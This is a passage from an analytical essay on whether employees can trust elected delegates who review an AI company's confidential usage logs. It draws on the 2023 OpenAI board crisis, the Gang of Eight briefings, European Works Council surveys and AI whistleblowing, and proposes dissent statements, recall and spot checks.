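By 20 November employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. They complained that the board had never provided written evidence, despite many requests. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

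The letter's explanation is that the board gave no reasons. That can't be the full explanation, because Sutskever and Murati both signed, and they knew the evidence better than almost anyone. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to reunite the company. He may have decided that Altman's faults mattered less than OpenAI's survival, and colleagues who had read the memo might have reached the same conclusion.

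The staff also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. For some employees, the shares were most of their wealth. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, he risked about $2 million in equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. His choice shows that some people will risk their equity to speak freely, but few would do so for directors who had not explained their decision.

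Many employees also liked Altman, and some later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign. Nobody can now tell how much each motive mattered, because the directors did not publish their evidence while staff were deciding whether to sign. In March 2024 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so staff again had to rely on a few people's account of the evidence.

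Delegates who found a misuse of the company's models would have an easier case to make than OpenAI's directors had. They could point to particular runs that a third party could check, whereas the directors had to show a pattern of evasiveness, which is hard to prove from a few screenshots. The directors planned in secret, which may have been necessary, but they had no account ready for staff to read on the first day. Delegates could easily make the same mistake, so they should write their account before they act, with customers' names and other secrets already removed.

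### Legislators who could not ask for help

OpenAI's directors could have said more than they did, but members of the US Congress briefed on secret programmes often cannot say more. When a president considers a covert action exceptionally sensitive, American law lets them inform only eight legislators, known as the "Gang of Eight". These are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each chamber's intelligence committee. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration held similarly small briefings on a National Security Agency programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without a warrant.

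On 17 July 2003 officials briefed the four intelligence committee leaders. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer of his own. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He left a sealed copy in the committee's secure rooms.

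Nobody outside this small circle learned of Rockefeller's objection until December 2005, when the New York Times revealed the programme and he released the letter. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that Rockefeller had supported the programme in briefings, and that a senator who really objected had many ways to act. The public could not tell who was right, because the briefings were secret.

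A similar dispute followed a briefing of the Gang of Eight in March 2004, when the Justice Department was refusing to certify that part of the surveillance was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the legislators had agreed that the surveillance should continue. Several who attended denied this. The administration could therefore cite the briefing as evidence of support, and legislators who disagreed had no public record to prove their objections.

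A company could tell staff that the delegates on its safety council had been "fully briefed" on a military contract, even if the council had no lawyer, no engineer and no permission to object in public. Employees would reasonably take the statement as approval. A safer rule would forbid leaders to cite a briefing unless the delegates had agreed to the wording.

Rockefeller's sealed envelope at least proved later that he had objected at the time. An AI company's delegates could file their objections with an outside lawyer or auditor, who would confirm the number each quarter without revealing the contents, so that other employees would know a disagreement existed. Those employees would also need some assurance that the delegates could get expert advice before agreeing to anything.

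Congress later adopted a modest version of layered access. Under a 2010 law, a president who restricts notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight must tell the other members of the intelligence committees that he has done so and give them a general description, so they at least know there is something to ask about.

The constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, and an AI company's employees have no such protection. But most of the company's secrets are not classified, so it could let its delegates consult an outside lawyer without breaking any law. If it forbids this, colleagues have good reason to give the delegates' reassurances less weight.

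### What European Works Council members report

A European Works Council brings together a multinational company's employee representatives from different countries to hear from its central management. EU law requires the members to report back to local representatives or, where there are none, to the workforce. In a 2008 survey, most members said they did so in some form. But some companies' agreements let management check a written report before colleagues see it, and management can also mark information as confidential.

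The European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's main union confederation, surveyed members again in 2018. *Can anybody hear us?* (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński, 2019) describes this as the largest survey of such representatives so far. Of the 5,099 members invited, 1,635 replied, from 365 councils (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński, 2020, *EBR und SEBR Umfrage 2018*). The researchers weighted the answers by country, industry and type of council, but this cannot correct for the possibility that members with a grievance were keener to reply. Union members made up 84% of the respondents.

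*EWC Confidential* (Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 2020) analyses the answers about secrecy. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and leaves out respondents who did not know.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management often refuses to give information on grounds of confidentiality | 39.4% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| I often feel limited in talking to the employees I represent because of confidentiality | 33.7% | 21.7% | 40.7% |
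| Employee representatives often challenge management over what is confidential | 45.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

These figures record members' impressions. Nobody counted how often managers invoked confidentiality or members kept something from their colleagues. Even so, if a third of elected or nominated representatives feel unable to speak freely about ordinary business plans, delegates who read AI usage logs would probably feel much more constrained.

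Meylemans and De Spiegelaere found that managers who shared more information imposed less secrecy. In their survey, 51% of council members who said that management often withheld information also felt limited in what they could tell colleagues, compared with 24% of those who disagreed that it did. Earlier interviews about four councils had shown the same pattern. In three of them, managers gave information late, when little of it was still sensitive, and marked it confidential anyway. The interviews alone would prove little, because the researchers had picked two of the four councils for their past disputes over secrecy, but the survey supports them.

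When a delegate says "I can't discuss that", her colleagues may therefore have reason to suspect that management tells her too little as well. The survey suggests that heavy secrecy is more likely under managers who withhold information from delegates than under managers who trust them with everything. This is only a correlation, though, and members who distrust their managers may complain both about secrecy and about being told too little.

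Distance from the information also seems to matter. About 36% of members who also held an office on their council, such as chair or secretary, agreed that management often withheld information, compared with 51% of substitute members. The officers may see more information, and they may also have grown closer to the managers they meet so often. If delegates become less suspicious after a year in the post, other employees could explain the change in the same two ways.

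In the four case studies, council members who challenged the labelling of information as confidential usually won more freedom to speak, but did not get information any earlier. Advice from a union coordinator, who had experience of other companies and did not depend on the members' employer for a job, helped them. In the survey, 49% of members with a coordinator said that representatives often challenged management, against 42% of those without one. That gap is small, and the coordinators may not be the cause, since unions may send them to the councils that already quarrel most.

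Being informed also gave members of European Works Councils little influence. De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński report that 98% of members said management discussed the company's finances with the council, but only 38.5% found the consultation on this subject useful. *Coordination and Interaction in European Works Councils* (Voss, Warneck and colleagues, 2022) reports from the same survey that about half thought there had been meaningful information and consultation on closures and job cuts, and only 27% found consultation on outsourcing useful.

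Employers are happier with the arrangement. HR Policy Global, an employers' group that was opposing changes to the law, ran a survey with 96 respondents in which 70% of companies called their council constructive or very constructive. Managers also worry more about leaks. Meylemans and De Spiegelaere cite a 2016 study of 37 councils in which 15% of employers, but only 2% of employees, strongly agreed that the process led to breaches of confidentiality.

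None of these surveys asked ordinary employees whether they believed their representatives. The members' answers show what might stop colleagues from trusting them, but not how many do.

### Does election make delegates more credible?

Nobody seems to have tested whether employees are more likely to believe a delegate's report on confidential records if the delegate was elected rather than appointed. The closest experiments compare elected leaders with leaders chosen at random. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (2012), Grossman and Baldassarri ran a game with 1,541 Ugandan farmers in which players could contribute to a common fund and one person could punish those who gave too little. Farmers contributed more when they had elected the punisher than when the punisher was picked by lottery.

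*Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment on groups stuck in a bad outcome that they could escape only together. Elected leaders were better than randomly chosen ones at getting their groups out. They also sent more useful messages, so part of their success may have come from what they said rather than from being elected.

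Both experiments suggest that people cooperate more readily with someone they have chosen, though people can cooperate with someone without believing them. The experiments also compared election with a lottery, which is fairer than appointment by the boss. Employees might well trust a randomly drawn colleague more than an executive's nominee. If so, the experiments understate the advantage of election over appointment.

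*The Shortfall in Formal Employee Participation at the European Workplace* (2018) found that representatives were less likely to want greater involvement where a works council represented staff than where a union body did. This difference disappeared where representatives considered management uncooperative and untrustworthy. The study is limited evidence on whether employees would trust delegates, because employees can elect either kind of body and the survey asked representatives, who may not share their colleagues' views. It does suggest that the form of representation matters least in companies where representatives distrust management, and staff there have the greatest need for representation.

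Staff who elect one council to handle pay, holidays and model misuse may choose a good wage negotiator who never reads the log. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) argues that voters who choose a politician have to judge many issues at once, so a dull subject such as electricity prices gets little attention, but that it becomes the only issue if they elect the regulator separately. US states that elected their utility regulators had policies more favourable to consumers. A company could avoid the problem by holding a separate ballot for the delegates who read the log.

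Colleagues may also wrongly trust delegates because they were elected, as happened when Siemens secretly backed some of the winners. An elected delegate with hidden loyalties may do more harm than an appointed one whose loyalties everybody knows.

### What AI company staff think of internal channels

Evidence on trust inside AI companies is thin and mostly comes from people who campaign for whistleblowers. Some current and former insiders have told campaigners that they did not understand their company's reporting system and felt uncomfortable asking about it. Others expected to face subtle trouble at work, rather than dismissal, if they filed an official report. Nobody knows how common these views are, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a campaigner.

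AIWI is trying to find out with an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It designed the survey with Coventry University, and the questions cover how companies evaluate concerns, which channels people use and what stops them from speaking up. No results seem to have appeared yet. The design shows how hard it is to study people who fear exposure. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show which company's staff trust its channels most.

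Known whistleblower cases are poor evidence of whether staff trust internal channels. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, all about safety risks or leadership at frontier companies, and lists them under public and regulatory channels. An employee whose manager fixed the problem would be unlikely to appear on such a list. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in November that it knew of no new whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI since that summer. That could mean that staff trusted the internal channels, had nothing to report or were afraid.

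OpenAI has given its staff reasons both to trust and to distrust it. Departing employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, a policy that became public in May 2024 and that OpenAI has since removed. But The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. A delegate who worked for that team would have the same conflict of interest.

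In January 2026 OpenAI published a longer policy, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders detailed criticism of the earlier version, so it had some stake in the improvement. Employees also don't necessarily trust a good policy. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October may have affected staff more than the policy did.

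At Google, some distrust comes from managers' earlier assurances that the company would not give in to the Pentagon. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that after Google signed the deal, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner objects to building such a powerful technology "on personal trust". Someone who accepts his account would conclude that managers gave reassurances whether or not they were true, as a captured delegate does in the Bayes example.

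Staff at some AI companies may trust their leaders too readily. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic follow their founder and mission more faithfully than staff at other AI companies. This is one anonymous person's opinion of a rival, but if it is right, Anthropic's staff might easily accept a delegate's reassurance. They might also resist an alarm about the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

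### Ways to earn trust

Delegates become more believable when they report something the leaders would have preferred to keep quiet. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a delegate is captured. She expects an honest delegate to have a 60% chance of publishing an embarrassing finding in a given year, and a captured one to have a 10% chance. After one such finding, her estimate of the chance of capture falls to 14%, and the delegate's next reassurance lowers her estimate of the chance of misuse to 2.5%, instead of the 5.8% it would be without the finding. The yearly override count in Turner's framework could supply this kind of evidence. Minor findings would not make delegates more believable, because a clever leader would let a captured delegate publish plenty of them.

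Four other measures would help, each with a different weakness:

- Colleagues elect the delegates in a separate ballot, so that the vote is about oversight and not about pay.
- Every delegate has the right to dissent publicly, without the others' permission.
- Staff can recall a delegate before the end of her term.
- Randomly chosen employees check a sample of the delegates' work.

The right to dissent may be the easiest to grant. Each quarter, every delegate could sign a fixed statement that she had full access and found no misuse, or decline to sign it. A refusal would warn colleagues without revealing any secrets. Suppose an employee thinks each of seven delegates has an independent 50% chance of being captured, and the delegates share what they find. The chance that all seven are captured is under 1%, so seven signatures lower the employee's estimate of the chance of misuse to 1.2%. If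 one executive picked all seven, and they are either all captured or all not, the estimate is 5.8% again, however many of them sign.

People may also ignore a vague warning. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not say what that interpretation was. Most people found out only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked proof that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A delegate's refusal to sign should therefore have a concrete consequence, such as automatically bringing in an outside reviewer with access to the same records.

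Letting staff recall delegates is riskier. They could remove a delegate who had grown too close to management, but they can't easily identify one without seeing the records. They would find it much easier to remove one who had threatened the value of their shares. If OpenAI's employees had been able to recall the board in November 2023, they would presumably have done so within days. A two-month delay between a petition and the vote would give the delegate time to produce evidence, and any alarm she had already sent to an outside body should stay in force whatever the result. The company could also release records after two years, once most of their secrets had lost their value, so that staff didn't have to rely on rumour when they voted.

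Spot checks let some employees verify the delegates' reports themselves. Suppose a company picks 20 employees at random each quarter, and each compares five full log entries with the delegates' reports on them. If captured delegates had misreported 5% of entries, the 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If they had misreported a single entry among 10,000, the chance would be only 1%. It would rise to 50% if that entry were for one of the 100 runs that used the most computing power and half of the checks went to those runs.

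These checks would give 80 more people a year a brief look at sensitive records. At the guessed leak rate of 1 in 1,000 people a year, that adds about an 8% chance of a leak each year, but each person could reveal only five entries. In a company of 5,000, an employee who knows 100 colleagues could expect to know one or two who had served in the past year. She could ask them whether anyone had steered them away from a file, and they could answer without revealing what was in it.
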